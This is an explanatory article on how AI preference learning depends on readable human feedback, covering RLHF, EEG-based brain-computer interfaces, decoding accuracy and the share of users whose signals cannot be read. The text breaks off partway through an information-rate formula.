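# Who gets left out when alignment depends on readable human feedback signals

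## What does a system need from a person to learn what they prefer?

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from their choices, ratings or reactions, so that an AI system can act on it. Most systems learn from typed text, clicks and ratings. Some learn from signals that software must first decode, such as speech, gaze, facial expression or brain activity, and software can decode these signals better for some people than for others.

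*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator whose user wears a cap of electrodes, while a program estimates from their brain activity how likely they are to be satisfied with a picture. If the estimate is below 0.5, the system rewrites the prompt and makes a new picture. Otherwise it accepts the picture and stops. The threshold is the same for everybody. Suppose Mara and Jonas each enter one of the paper's prompts, which asks for seven ice cubes and three coins. Both get the wrong number of cubes and dislike the picture, but Mara's estimate is 0.3 and Jonas's is 0.6. Mara gets another attempt, while Jonas keeps the wrong number of cubes. A false alarm only produces one unnecessary picture. Missing a user's dissatisfaction is worse, because the loop ends, the user has nothing further to react to, and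 the system counts the picture as a success.

### Learning from comparisons

The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gained wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores an answer by how much people are likely to like it. The reward model is usually another language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Finally, developers adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, with the reward model standing in for the people who compared the answers.

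Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how liking becomes choosing. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every option has a hidden score, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more reliably a person picks the option with the higher one:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β(r_a − r_b))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which (with β set to 1) means minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. If the chosen answer already scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, this penalty is about 0.05 and the pair barely changes the scores. If it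 scores 3 points lower, the penalty is about 3.05 and the pair changes them much more. Judgements recorded the wrong way round will often have this larger effect.

The noise parameter β sets how closely a person's choices follow the scores. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the chance that they pick the better option approaches 100%. Standard reward models leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everyone, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example of its effect. If a person labels a pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling the noise (halving β) lowers that to 75%.

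Choices alone do not reveal β, because the formula contains only the product of β and the gap. A person with strong tastes and erratic choices therefore looks the same as a person with mild tastes and steady ones. Telling the two apart requires some comparisons where the true scores are already known. Guessing β is risky, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that guessing too high, which treats the choices as more reliable than they are, is especially harmful to the learned reward.

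Researchers introduced β to describe a person's own inconsistency. When a decoder relays the person's choices to the system, β also reflects the decoder's mistakes, so someone with a firm preference can look erratic. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that a fixed β treats every departure from the person's real preference as random noise, so it cannot represent errors that consistently lean one way.

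A system can learn one reward model for everybody or one for each person. Standard RLHF learns a single model by combining all the comparisons as though one reward function had generated them. According to *PEBS* (2026), a paper on correcting for differences between raters, the result fits the average rater but no actual person. Personalisation replaces the shared score r with a score r_i for person i. Training a separate model for each person typically takes thousands of comparisons from that person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 10 to 20 answers by learning a small set of base reward functions from many people, then estimating only how to weight them for each new person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also needs little data from each person, because it uses a model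 that infers a new person's reward function from a few examples.

Learning a person's preferences from only a few answers is riskier when that person is hard to read. If a system builds a profile from ten answers and misreads two, a fifth of its evidence is wrong. A model that pools many people's answers would hardly be affected by those errors, but it would also reflect little of that person's tastes.

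### From judgement to update

Feedback works in four steps. A person forms a judgement, the judgement produces a signal, a program called a decoder turns that signal into a verdict such as "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and the system updates its behaviour. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) formalises much the same route, from a raw measurement through a "translation" to a reward model and then to the system's behaviour. The translation is trivial for a thumbs-up button, because the measurement is already the verdict, but a grimace or a brain signal has to be translated by a statistical model, which makes errors of its own.

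The judgement itself can be a problem, because people do not always have a settled one. Zhang and colleagues had participants rate every image twice in a row and discarded the trials where the ratings disagreed. That is sensible when building a training set, but a system in daily use also receives feedback from ambivalent people, without a second rating to reveal their ambivalence.

A person may hold a firm judgement that barely shows in the signal. Some people complain readily and some never do, and Metz and colleagues note that a designer may interpret the absence of feedback as silent agreement. That is the wrong default for a person like Jonas. Bodily signals also depend on circumstances. *Errare machinale est*, a review by Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) of the brain's responses to errors, reports that these responses tend to be smaller when people watch a machine than when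 they control it.

The decoder then has to read the signal correctly and attribute it to the right cause. A person may be frowning at a slow connection rather than at the answer. Reading accuracy, written q, is the share of a person's true judgements that the decoder gets right. If satisfied and dissatisfied judgements are equally common, tossing a coin gives q = 0.5. Reading accuracy is specific to one person and one decoder, and it can vary a good deal across people using the same equipment. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) reports decoding some participants only marginally better than chance.

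A system can interpret feedback correctly and still make a bad update. "Not satisfied" doesn't identify what was wrong, so in the ice-cube system another model has to infer the fault when it rewrites the prompt. A system may also apply a complaint too widely. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan, which is a reason to change only that user's recipes. When a language model sorted real complaints from chat logs for the paper, it classified 47.9% as ones that should apply to every future user with the same question.

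The weight given to the feedback also matters. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) trained a simulated robot arm on a task reward plus a decoded brain signal multiplied by a weight. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without the brain signal, 37% at a weight of 0.3 and only 14% at 0.5. The spread around these averages was very wide, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but Kim and colleagues plausibly suggest that success dropped because a heavy weight amplifies the noise in the readings along with the information.

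### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is what a person gives on purpose, such as a rating or a press of a button. Implicit feedback is what a system reads from reactions that the person did not mean as a message. (Metz and colleagues draw the line a little differently and count a spoken complaint as implicit, since software has to interpret it.)

Developers want implicit feedback because it arrives continuously and takes no effort from the user. Explicit feedback is scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Kim also objects that button presses and preference labels interrupt what people are doing and add to their mental load. Search engines and recommender systems have long learned from clicks instead, but people chatting with a language model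 seldom click on anything.

Chang and colleagues tried mouse movements and gaze instead. They recorded both about ten times a second, using ordinary webcams for gaze, while crowd workers read and compared answers from language models. After quality checks, 59 workers remained in the dataset. A reward model given only the text predicted the preferred answer 55% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Adding the mouse and gaze traces raised this to 64%, which still left more than a third of predictions wrong. Reading habits also differed sharply. Some people read steadily to the end, some doubled back, and some barely read the answer at all, so the same pause over a paragraph may mean different things for different readers.

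Remarks that users make during a chat ("no, I meant the other file") fall between the two categories, and researchers disagree about how useful they are. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that learning from the content of such remarks helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the way researchers score the results. In real conversations, their larger model fixed the problem a user had raised in 89% of cases when it saw the remark and in 70% when it did not, yet an AI judge comparing the two revisions often preferred the one that had not addressed the problem. Their measure of "fixed" agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The measure was much more reliable on artificial examples with a planted error, where the remarks also helped.

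### Reading a reaction from the scalp

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is portable by the standards of brain recording and precise in time, but the voltages are tiny, and blinks and eye movements contaminate them. Keyl, Schneiders and colleagues (2019), in *Differences in Characteristics of Error-Related Potentials*, used 64 electrodes, kept only slow fluctuations between 1 and 10 cycles per second, cut out bad stretches by eye, and then removed the traces of eye movements using separate recordings in which participants only blinked and looked around. Even after cleaning, a single response is still hard to pick out. *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller* describes how brain-controlled spelling systems deal with this by flashing the same letters repeatedly. That isn't possible with a person's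 first reaction to an AI's answer, which happens only once.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain activity into commands or information about the user's state. Usually, the system records the activity, cleans the signal, extracts informative features and passes them to a classifier, whose output drives a device. In an active BCI, the user produces the signal deliberately, for instance by imagining a hand movement to steer a wheelchair. A passive BCI picks up activity that the user doesn't produce deliberately, so it could supply implicit feedback on what an AI system does.

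Passive systems most often look for the error-related potential, a brief change in EEG after a person notices an error, their own or a machine's. *Error-related potentials* (Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues, 2022) includes among its triggers seeing another person or an intelligent agent make a mistake, as someone watching an AI work might. When a BCI gets a command wrong, the response to the error, minus the response to a correct action, shows a small positive peak about 200 milliseconds after the person sees the result, a larger negative one at about 250 and a larger positive one at about 320. In an early study of five people, described in a review by Chavarriaga and colleagues, researchers could tell errors from correct actions about 80% of the time from single responses. The same review links the potential to outcomes that differ from what the person expected. Surprise and dislike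 usually go together when a machine errs, but a user who has come to expect bad answers might dislike the next one without being very surprised.

Calibration means recording labelled examples from one person to fit the decoder to them. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) had two participants watch a cursor jump around a grid, in blocks of 178 jumps, and silently judge whether each jump was an acceptable move towards a target. The fitted decoders classified 67% and 64% of the jumps correctly, where anything above 56% was better than chance. Fitting a decoder to the individual generally helps, but it takes time, and the decoder becomes less accurate as the person's attention shifts and they tire. *Detection of Error-Related Potentials in Stroke Patients from EEG* notes that these changes may be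 more pronounced after a stroke.

Calibration also needs labels. Zhang and colleagues got theirs from button presses, which some of the people who most need a brain channel cannot make. The grid task needs no button because the grid's geometry determines which cursor jumps are wrong, but the resulting decoder is fitted to cursor jumps. When Mihić Zidar and colleagues ran their grid-trained decoder continuously, its output drifted up and down between events, both during conversation and on the grid recordings used to train it. They did not test it further on speech.

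### Weak and atypical signals

The system may have missed Jonas's complaint for one of two reasons. His signal may be weak, meaning that it carries little information about his judgement however anyone decodes it. Or it may be atypical, meaning that it carries the information in a pattern the decoder was not trained on, so the decoder systematically misreads him.

Error-related potentials appear to be weaker after spinal cord injury. Keyl and colleagues compared 11 people with such injuries with 11 able-bodied people of the same sex and similar age. The response to an error had the same shape in both groups, but at an electrode over the front and middle of the head, the main positive peak averaged 1.29 microvolts (millionths of a volt) in the injured group and 2.79 in the able-bodied group. The negative deflection before that peak was also smaller, at −0.27 microvolts against −1.55, and it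 differed reliably between errors and correct actions only in the able-bodied group. Keyl and colleagues measured averages and did not try to decode single responses, so it is unknown how much decoding accuracy would fall.

The P300, a positive peak in brain activity that many spelling systems rely on, can be atypical in some users. It normally appears about 300 milliseconds after a rare or informative event, but *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Visual Evoked Potential-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a systematic review, cites work that put it at around 500 milliseconds in disabled users. A decoder trained to detect the peak at around 300 milliseconds would miss a good response that came later, though one fitted to the later peak might find it. A signal can also be both atypical and weak. The late peak was smaller, at about 1.5 microvolts against 2, so moving the detection window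 would recover some of the missed responses, but perhaps not all of them.

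## Can approval be read from brain signals, and in whom has this been tested?

In laboratory tests, decoders have distinguished approval from disapproval well above chance using EEG alone. But the groups were small, and in some experiments no participants were reacting to the AI system that the signals trained.

Four projects from 2025 and 2026 use brain signals in different ways. Zhang and colleagues used them to determine whether an image generator should try again. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used them to train a simulated robot arm. In September 2026, KAIST, a South Korean university, announced Neural Value Alignment, a method that uses EEG to work out whether an AI has misunderstood what a person wants or is only pursuing it the wrong way. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous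 Vehicle Control*, a 2026 conference paper, turns drivers' brain responses into a reward for a self-driving car.

| Project | People who supplied EEG | Decoding accuracy | What happened live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 healthy people, mean age 21.5 | 80.68% | The full loop; five people rated its pictures |
| Kim and colleagues | 12 people who had watched a real robot | Mostly 70–90% | Nothing; the researchers replayed old recordings |
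| KAIST | Number not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | People watched an AI; the AI's adaptation was a simulation |
| *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* | 20 people in a driving simulator | Does not apply: a network predicts the response from the road scene | Only the recording of EEG |

### Satisfaction with a picture

In Zhang and colleagues' study, ten participants wore 64 electrodes and each judged 130 pictures, each paired with a prompt, in a session of about an hour and a half. Some prompts had a checkable answer, such as a number of objects, and others were more a matter of taste. After seeing both prompt and picture, participants pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The researchers gave the decoder the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the press because they wanted it to read the judgement, not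 the finger movement.

The best decoder, a large network called LaBraM that other researchers had already trained on many EEG recordings, classified 80.68% of the judgements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A much simpler classifier managed 77.85%, so the result doesn't depend on one complex model. It also doesn't seem to come from people preparing to press. Accuracy was 80.40% when the decoder saw only the period from two seconds to one second before the press, and the electrodes over the brain's movement areas contributed least. Removing the frontal electrodes lowered accuracy the most, but only to 75.88%. This is decent evidence that EEG carries some information about how a person evaluates a picture.

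The researchers discarded trials with inconsistent ratings, so the 80.68% figure applies only to settled opinions. They argue that an ambivalent person doesn't produce a clear error response. If they are right, the decoder would do worse on half-formed reactions.

An appendix plots how well the decoder read each participant but gives no exact figures. All ten were clearly above chance, some a little better than the average and some a little worse. That is encouraging, but a sample of ten could miss people whose signals can't be read. If 15% of healthy young adults gave unreadable signals, a random group of ten would include none of them about one time in five (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the decoder suits "heterogeneous user populations", but ten healthy people of about the same age are weak evidence for that. They concede in the same appendix that performance without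 calibration to the individual is "still limited".

They then ran the loop with seven image generators, comparing the first picture from each with the final one after at most five rewrites of the prompt. The five raters found 65% of the first pictures from GPT-4o's image generator satisfactory, and 92% of the final ones. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older and weaker model, the share rose from 3% to 28%. The raters gave their verdicts by hand, so the decoder's mistakes could not inflate these figures.

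These gains are large, but it is hard to say how much of them came from the brain signal. The model that rewrites the prompt sees the original request and the faulty picture, and it is instructed to fix any mismatch. It can count ice cubes without EEG. The decoder only determines whether to continue. Zhang and colleagues point out that ratings climbed steadily over successive rounds, and they take this as a sign that EEG supplies a "consistent optimization gradient". But one would also expect a steady climb if a competent model revised its own work five times. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no condition that rewrote the prompt without EEG, whether always five times or after a coin toss. A better test would use two people who disagree about the same picture. If the brain signal guides the revisions, one of them should get a new picture and the other should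 keep the old one.

Errors also add up in a loop like this. If the decoder misses 19% of complaints, its mistakes are independent, and Jonas dislikes five pictures in a row, the chance that it catches all five complaints is 0.81⁵, or about 35%. About two times in three, it will accept a picture he doesn't want. If it caught only 65% of his complaints, it would accept one of the five about 88% of the time. This matters less with a better image generator, because Jonas will seldom see five bad pictures in a row.

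### Are weak decoders good enough?

Kim and colleagues draw a much more optimistic conclusion about people whose signals are hard to read. They trained a simulated robot arm using EEG from a public dataset, recorded while 12 people watched a real robot that sometimes made mistakes. No one watched the simulated arm itself. A decoder estimated p, the probability that a stretch of EEG contained an error-related potential, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p. The arm had to pick up a red can and put it down at a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread.

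Three groups of arms learned this task from different rewards. The first got "sparse" rewards, which means a reward for finishing and a penalty for each collision. The second got "dense" rewards, which added a bonus for staying close to an ideal path that the designers had worked out beforehand. The third got the sparse rewards plus the decoded brain signal. In the last third of training, the arms succeeded at these rates:

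- sparse rewards: 0.00
- sparse rewards plus brain signal: 0.39
- dense rewards: 0.54

The standard deviations were 0.39 with the brain signal and 0.45 with dense rewards. These are close to the largest possible for a success rate, so many runs must have succeeded almost always or almost never.

The decoders were right 70–90% of the time for most of the 12 people, but barely better than chance for a few. The arms still learned something from the weaker decoders, and Kim and colleagues write that "performance above chance level is often sufficient" to get results comparable to dense rewards. In a master's thesis on the same experiment, Kim lists this robustness as one of the method's contributions. If it held in general, people whose signals are hard to decode would be only slightly disadvantaged.

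An inaccurate decoder might still work for training a robot arm because the training takes 150,000 steps. If the decoder's mistakes are random, they tend to cancel out over that many steps, while the small amount of true information accumulates. A person looking at one picture gives only one reading, so there are no other readings to cancel out its error. Repetition wouldn't help someone with an atypical signal if the decoder misread it the same way every time, because the repeated readings would only reinforce the mistake.

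Even for the arm, the experiment doesn't fully support the claim. The arm that learned from brain signals also received rewards for finishing and penalties for collisions. These weren't enough by themselves in the time allowed, so the brain signals evidently helped, but the rewards and penalties already defined the task. A system learning a preference doesn't have its goal specified in advance.

A related problem is that the scoring ignored differences in what people prefer. Kim and colleagues say, plausibly, that people like a robot to keep some distance from nearby objects even if the route is longer. People presumably differ in how much distance they like. Yet the researchers evaluated every arm on success, collisions and closeness to the same expert path, regardless of whose brain signals were used. An arm that had learned one person's preference for very wide clearances would have scored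 worse for it. The arms trained with brain signals did take less direct routes than the arms with dense rewards (path efficiency was 0.59 against 0.74), which the researchers attribute to users' implicit preferences. But the arms with sparse rewards, which used no brain signals, were about as indirect (0.60).

The 12 people's EEG was recorded years earlier, while they watched a different robot. To turn it into feedback on the simulated arm, the program had to pair each new movement with a recorded response, and the paper doesn't explain how it chose the response. If it played "error" recordings when the arm did something wrong, the designers had defined what counted as wrong, and the EEG only added noise to their definition. If it played the recordings in order, regardless of what the arm did, the feedback contained no judgement of the arm. The first reading makes this a useful test of how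 much noise a learning algorithm can tolerate, but on either reading the arm didn't learn what a particular person wanted.

Kim and colleagues reported that higher decoding accuracy generally went with better results, so people whose brain signals were harder to decode tended to get arms that performed worse.

The benefit looked smaller in the follow-up experiment, which used the same 12 people's recordings on a similar task. Kim and colleagues trained for 250,000 steps this time, and the arms reached 22% with sparse rewards alone and at most 37% with the brain signal. The gap between 0.39 and 0.00 in the first experiment therefore seems partly due to how early training stopped.

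The two experiments also gave conflicting results on how heavily to weight the signal. In the first, the researchers tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the heaviest produced the best returns. In the second, a weight of 0.5 was worse than leaving the brain signal out. The reward formula had changed from 1 − p to 0.5 − p, so that the signal would add nothing when p was 0.5 and would lower the arm's reward when an error was more likely than not. This change and the longer training may explain some of the difference, but no experiment tested them separately.

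The arms trained with a weight of 0.5 averaged 1.86 collisions, the fewest of any group, compared with 2.54 for the arms with no brain signal. Kim and colleagues suggest that they failed to finish the job because they had become too cautious. A system that gives heavy weight to noisy negative feedback can learn to do as little as possible, and a person with a poor decoder produces a lot of such feedback. The researchers applied the best weight, 0.3, to all 12 people, and learning sped up for nearly everyone. It is unclear whether a lower weight would have been better for the people with the weakest decoders. The follow-up describes the decoders inconsistently, once as trained on the other 11 people and once as trained on each person's own data, so it is poor evidence on whether a newcomer could skip calibration.

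### Checking that the brain signal did the work

Both the picture loop and the robot arm lack a comparison that would isolate the contribution of EEG. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) offers one. It starts from a system that already makes predictions without EEG and asks, for every single case, whether adding EEG improves them. The measure, called system gain, is the reduction in prediction loss:

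G = loss without EEG − loss with EEG

Suppose the loss is −log of the probability given to the right answer. If the existing system gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and EEG raises that to 0.8, the gain is about +0.13. If EEG lowers it to 0.6, the gain is about −0.15. The system's final answer is the same in all three cases, so a count of correct answers would miss the change. A second measure compares the result with predictions made from shuffled recordings, to check whether the improvement depends on pairing each case with its own EEG. If shuffled EEG helps just as much, the benefit doesn't depend on what the person was thinking at that moment.

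EEG can make individual predictions worse even where it helps on average, so the paper proposes using it selectively. A shuffled-EEG control would be easy to add to the robot-arm experiments. If an arm trained on shuffled EEG also reached 39%, that result could not be attributed to information in the brain signal.

### Wrong goal or wrong method

A signal that a person is "not satisfied" doesn't show what they objected to. Researchers at KAIST, working with Microsoft Research Asia, try to read a more specific objection from brain signals. Suppose a thirsty person wants a drink. If a robot starts tidying the cup away, it has the wrong goal, and the researchers call the brain's response a reward prediction error. If the robot brings the drink by an unexpected route, it has the right goal but a surprising method, and they call the response a state prediction error.

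EEG recordings from people watching an AI perform tasks showed one pattern when the AI used the wrong method, another when it pursued the wrong goal, and a third when it did both. A deep-learning decoder sorts these responses. The AI keeps its goal and changes its actions after a wrong-method signal, but searches again for what the person wanted after a wrong-goal signal.

This would be an advance on the yes-or-no signal if the decoder is reliable, but KAIST's announcement gives no accuracy figure or number of participants. The adaptation was tested in simulation, where the method adjusted faster than competing methods when a person's goal suddenly changed or some of the brain feedback was missing. Missing feedback is less harmful than misread feedback, because the AI can continue with its best guess when a signal doesn't arrive, whereas a misread signal can lead it to abandon a correct guess.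 More categories make the feedback more useful for people whose signals are easy to decode, but they also create more ways to misread everyone else. If the decoder mistook someone's wrong-method response for a wrong-goal response, for example, the robot would drop the right task every time it took an odd route.

Work on conversation is at an earlier stage. Mihić Zidar and colleagues have measured their decoders' accuracy only on the cursor task, and only in two people.

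### Learning from brains that are no longer there

In the driving study, twenty people drove in a realistic simulator while researchers recorded their brain responses to sudden events, such as the car in front braking. The typical response was a positive swing about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the event. Later swings were associated with slower braking, although the evidence for this link was weak (p = 0.044). A neural network then learned to predict the strength of the response from the view of the road, so the system doesn't need to read the user's brain signals. The predicted response became part of the reward for a driving agent, and the agent got better at avoiding collisions.

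Because the network takes the scene as its input, nobody in the finished car needs to wear electrodes, and a passenger with an unreadable EEG gets the same ride as everyone else. The project gains this advantage over the other three by not adapting to the individual passenger. The car learns how strongly the 20 drivers tended to respond to a given scene, so an anxious passenger who would like it to brake sooner has no way to make it do so. This hardly matters for collisions, which almost everybody wants to avoid, but it would matter more for following distance or speed on an empty road, where people want different things.

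Both kinds of system depend on the person noticing the event. In an EEG study of 27 people reading text, brain activity revealed an AI's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) only when the reader had spotted them. Brain signals therefore can't be used to catch errors the reader missed, a limit they share with a thumbs-down button.

### People who cannot speak or type

Zhang and colleagues designed their system for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Many people with ALS lose the ability to speak or type while their thinking and preferences remain intact. Clicking, gesturing and making facial expressions also require muscles. A language model trained on typed comparisons learns nothing from people who can't make them, so it will be fitted entirely to other people's preferences.

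For such a person, the alternative to an 81% accurate decoder may be no feedback at all, rather than a keyboard. Even a fairly reliable "no" is very valuable, because it lets them refuse what a machine has made for them. Deliberate answers can also be repeated, and if the errors are independent, asking three times and taking the majority would raise accuracy from 81% to about 90%. Reactions that arise without effort are also attractive, because spelling out a complaint letter by letter is exhausting even for people who can do it. Withholding the technology until it reads everyone equally well would leave the people with the fewest options waiting longest.

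A cautious design can limit the damage from misreadings. In a 2026 workshop proposal about household cleaning robots, Nguyen recommends treating what the software infers from EEG as a suggestion that the user can confirm or veto, instead of as a command. This addresses what interface designers call the Midas touch problem, where a system acts on every signal a user gives off, intended or not. A user who can blink or move a finger can veto that way, but one who can do neither has to use the same brain signals that the system may have just misread.

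The strong case for building such systems is also a case for testing them on the people they are meant for. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on ten healthy people of student age. Good results in that group may not carry over, because error-related potentials appear to be weaker after spinal cord injury, and ALS could change the signal in other ways. A more basic obstacle is that their decoder finds the moment of judgement by counting back from a button press, which the intended user can't make. The decoder would need another way to locate that moment, and the 80.68% was measured with button presses available.

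## How many people cannot be read by a brain-computer interface?

In two large studies, 40% and 54% of healthy adults could not reliably steer a computer by imagining movements. With interfaces that use flashing or flickering symbols, only about 10% failed, even though the required accuracy was higher. Researchers call it BCI inefficiency, or "BCI illiteracy" in older papers, when a user does not reach a set accuracy, often 70%, with a given BCI. These rates are for interfaces that people operate on purpose, so they do not carry over directly to a system that passively reads whether someone approves.

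### Three kinds of EEG interface

Interfaces controlled by imagined movement rely on a rhythm of roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second over the brain areas that control movement. The rhythm weakens when a person moves a hand or imagines moving it. Imagining the left hand moving mostly affects the right side of the brain, and vice versa, so a decoder can compare the two sides and move a cursor left or right. Nothing on the screen triggers this pattern automatically, so users have to find a way of imagining that works. They usually do this by rehearsing how the movement feels, because a movement they only picture is harder to decode.

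A rare-event interface detects the P300, the brain response used in spelling systems. Groups of letters flash in turn while the user counts the flashes of the letter they want, and the decoder picks the letter whose flashes evoke the clearest P300. In a flicker interface, several targets flicker at different rates and the user looks at one. Activity in the visual areas at the back of the brain follows that target's rhythm, and the decoder picks the target whose rate best fits the recording.

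The two visual kinds work for far more people than imagined movement does. Rupp (2014), in *Challenges in clinical applications of brain computer interfaces*, reports that among users without training, 81% scored below 80% with imagined movement, compared with 11% for rare events and 4% for flicker. A flash evokes a response in almost anyone who pays attention to it, whereas imagined movement depends on a rhythm that some people barely have and a mental technique that some don't find. Scalp electrodes can also miss activity inside the folds of the brain's surface, as *High Theta and Low Alpha Powers May Be Indicative of BCI-Illiteracy* mentions.

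### The same people on all three

Comparing failure rates across studies is risky because the participants and equipment differ. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *EEG dataset and OpenBMI toolbox for three BCI paradigms*, avoided this problem by testing the same 54 healthy people, aged 24 to 35, on three kinds of interface. Each person attended two sessions of almost three and a half hours, on different days, and 38 of them had never used a BCI. Following earlier papers, Lee and colleagues counted accuracy below 70% as failure for imagined movement and below 90% for the other two.

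| Interface | Options | Average accuracy | Cut-off | Failed, day 1 | Failed, day 2 | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement | 2 | 71.1% | 70% | 30 of 54 | 28 of 54 | 53.7% |
| Rare events | 36 | 96.7% | 90% | 6 of 54 | 6 of 54 | 11.1% |
| Flicker | 4 | 95.1% | 90% | 7 of 54 | 4 of 54 | 10.2% |

Only 15 people passed on every kind of interface on both days. The other 39 failed on at least one kind but could use another. Accuracy on imagined movement had practically no correlation with accuracy on rare events (−0.04) or flicker (0.06), so failing at imagined movement barely predicts how well someone will do with the visual kinds. All 25 people who scored below 70% on imagined movement on both days reached at least 90% on one of the visual interfaces both times.

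Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody failed all three, but this is true only if both days count. One participant missed every cut-off on the first day, with 63% on imagined movement, 86% on rare events and 53% on flicker, then scored 78% on imagined movement on the second. Even on the first day, this person's signals were still readable, since the 86% is the share of letters they got right on a 36-symbol speller. The participants were young and healthy, and the visual interfaces need good eyesight and a steady gaze, which some disabled users don't have.

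### Eighty beginners

Sannelli, Vidaurre and colleagues (2019), in *A large scale screening study with a SMR-based BCI*, looked more closely at why imagined movement fails. They tested 80 healthy beginners aged 17 to 65, each wearing a cap with 128 electrodes for a session of about five hours. For calibration, participants imagined moving the left hand, the right hand and a foot, 75 times each, without feedback. The researchers picked the two movements the software could best tell apart and fitted a decoder to them. Participants then imagined those two movements to steer a cursor in real time, in up to three runs of 100 attempts.

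The 80 people fell into three groups:

- 48 people (60%) reached 70% in calibration and again live, where they averaged 86%.
- 14 people (17.5%) did well in calibration, with an average of 81%, but dropped to 62% live.
- 18 people (22.5%) were already below 70% in calibration. They averaged 54% live, where guessing would give 50%.

The last two groups make up the 40% who did not gain control.

Many of the people whose accuracy dropped were producing a usable signal that no longer suited the decoder. At least 11 participants developed a different brain pattern once they could see the cursor move, while the decoder was still set to detect the old one. At least six held a good pattern for only about two seconds, but the system scored each attempt by the cursor's final position. Some people got tired, and at least two misunderstood the task or changed their approach completely. Most of these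 problems came from atypical signals or poor timing, and a better decoder or a different scoring rule could fix some of them.

Weak signals were more common among the 18 people who failed from the start, whose resting rhythm was almost flat on average. But only 7 of the 80 participants had practically no resting rhythm, and some of the 18 had one in an unexpected place. When people in this group actually moved their limbs, the median decoding accuracy was above 70%, so their brains did produce readable activity related to movement, even if imagining a movement didn't produce a clear enough signal.

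### Where 15–30% and 10–50% come from

Most papers repeat one of two ranges instead of measuring a failure rate. The 15–30% range was in print by 2009, when *Towards a cure for BCI illiteracy* (Blankertz and Vidaurre, 2009), a short conference abstract, described it as "estimated" and gave no source. The abstract also mentions a screening study of 80 people that sorted users into the same three groups, apparently the study that Sannelli and colleagues later published in full. The failure rate in that study was 40%, well above the range.

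*Neuronal avalanches as a predictive biomarker for guiding tailored BCI training programs*, from May 2026, still repeats the estimate. *Cognitive load gating system in motor imagery BCIs*, from July 2026, also repeats it and adds that these people fail "regardless of how much additional training they receive". Blankertz and Vidaurre reported nearly the opposite in their abstract, which describes five people who had previously failed but gained control within one session.

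Sannelli and colleagues support the 10–50% range by citing a study of 99 people at a public exhibition. *A Neurophysiological Stratification Framework for Intermediate Motor Imagery-BCI Users* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, in which 93% of participants scored above 60% but only 20% scored above 80%. The 10–50% range is hard to interpret without a cut-off, because the failure rate in this study was about 7% with a cut-off of 60% and about 80% with a cut-off of 80%.

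The upper end may have another origin. Sannelli and colleagues also repeat a claim that about 20% of users gain no control and a further 30% gain only poor control, or 50% in total. *Consumer-grade EEG devices* attributes very similar shares to a study of 23 untrained people. That would be about five people whose brain rhythm was too weak and seven who could use the interface, but slowly. If this study is the source, more than half of the people counted as failures were slow users.

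### How the definition changes the rate

The 70% cut-off comes from research on communication. Sannelli and colleagues trace it to an observation that users start to feel in control just above that level, and *Autonomous Parameter Adjustment for SSVEP-Based BCIs* credits it to a paper by Perelmouter and Birbaumer. It is a reasonable rule of thumb for a device with two options, but it means something quite different for a device with many. A standard formula, which Lee and colleagues also use, gives the information in each choice, measured in bits:

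B = log₂N + A log₂A + (1 − A) log₂((1 − A)/(N − 1))

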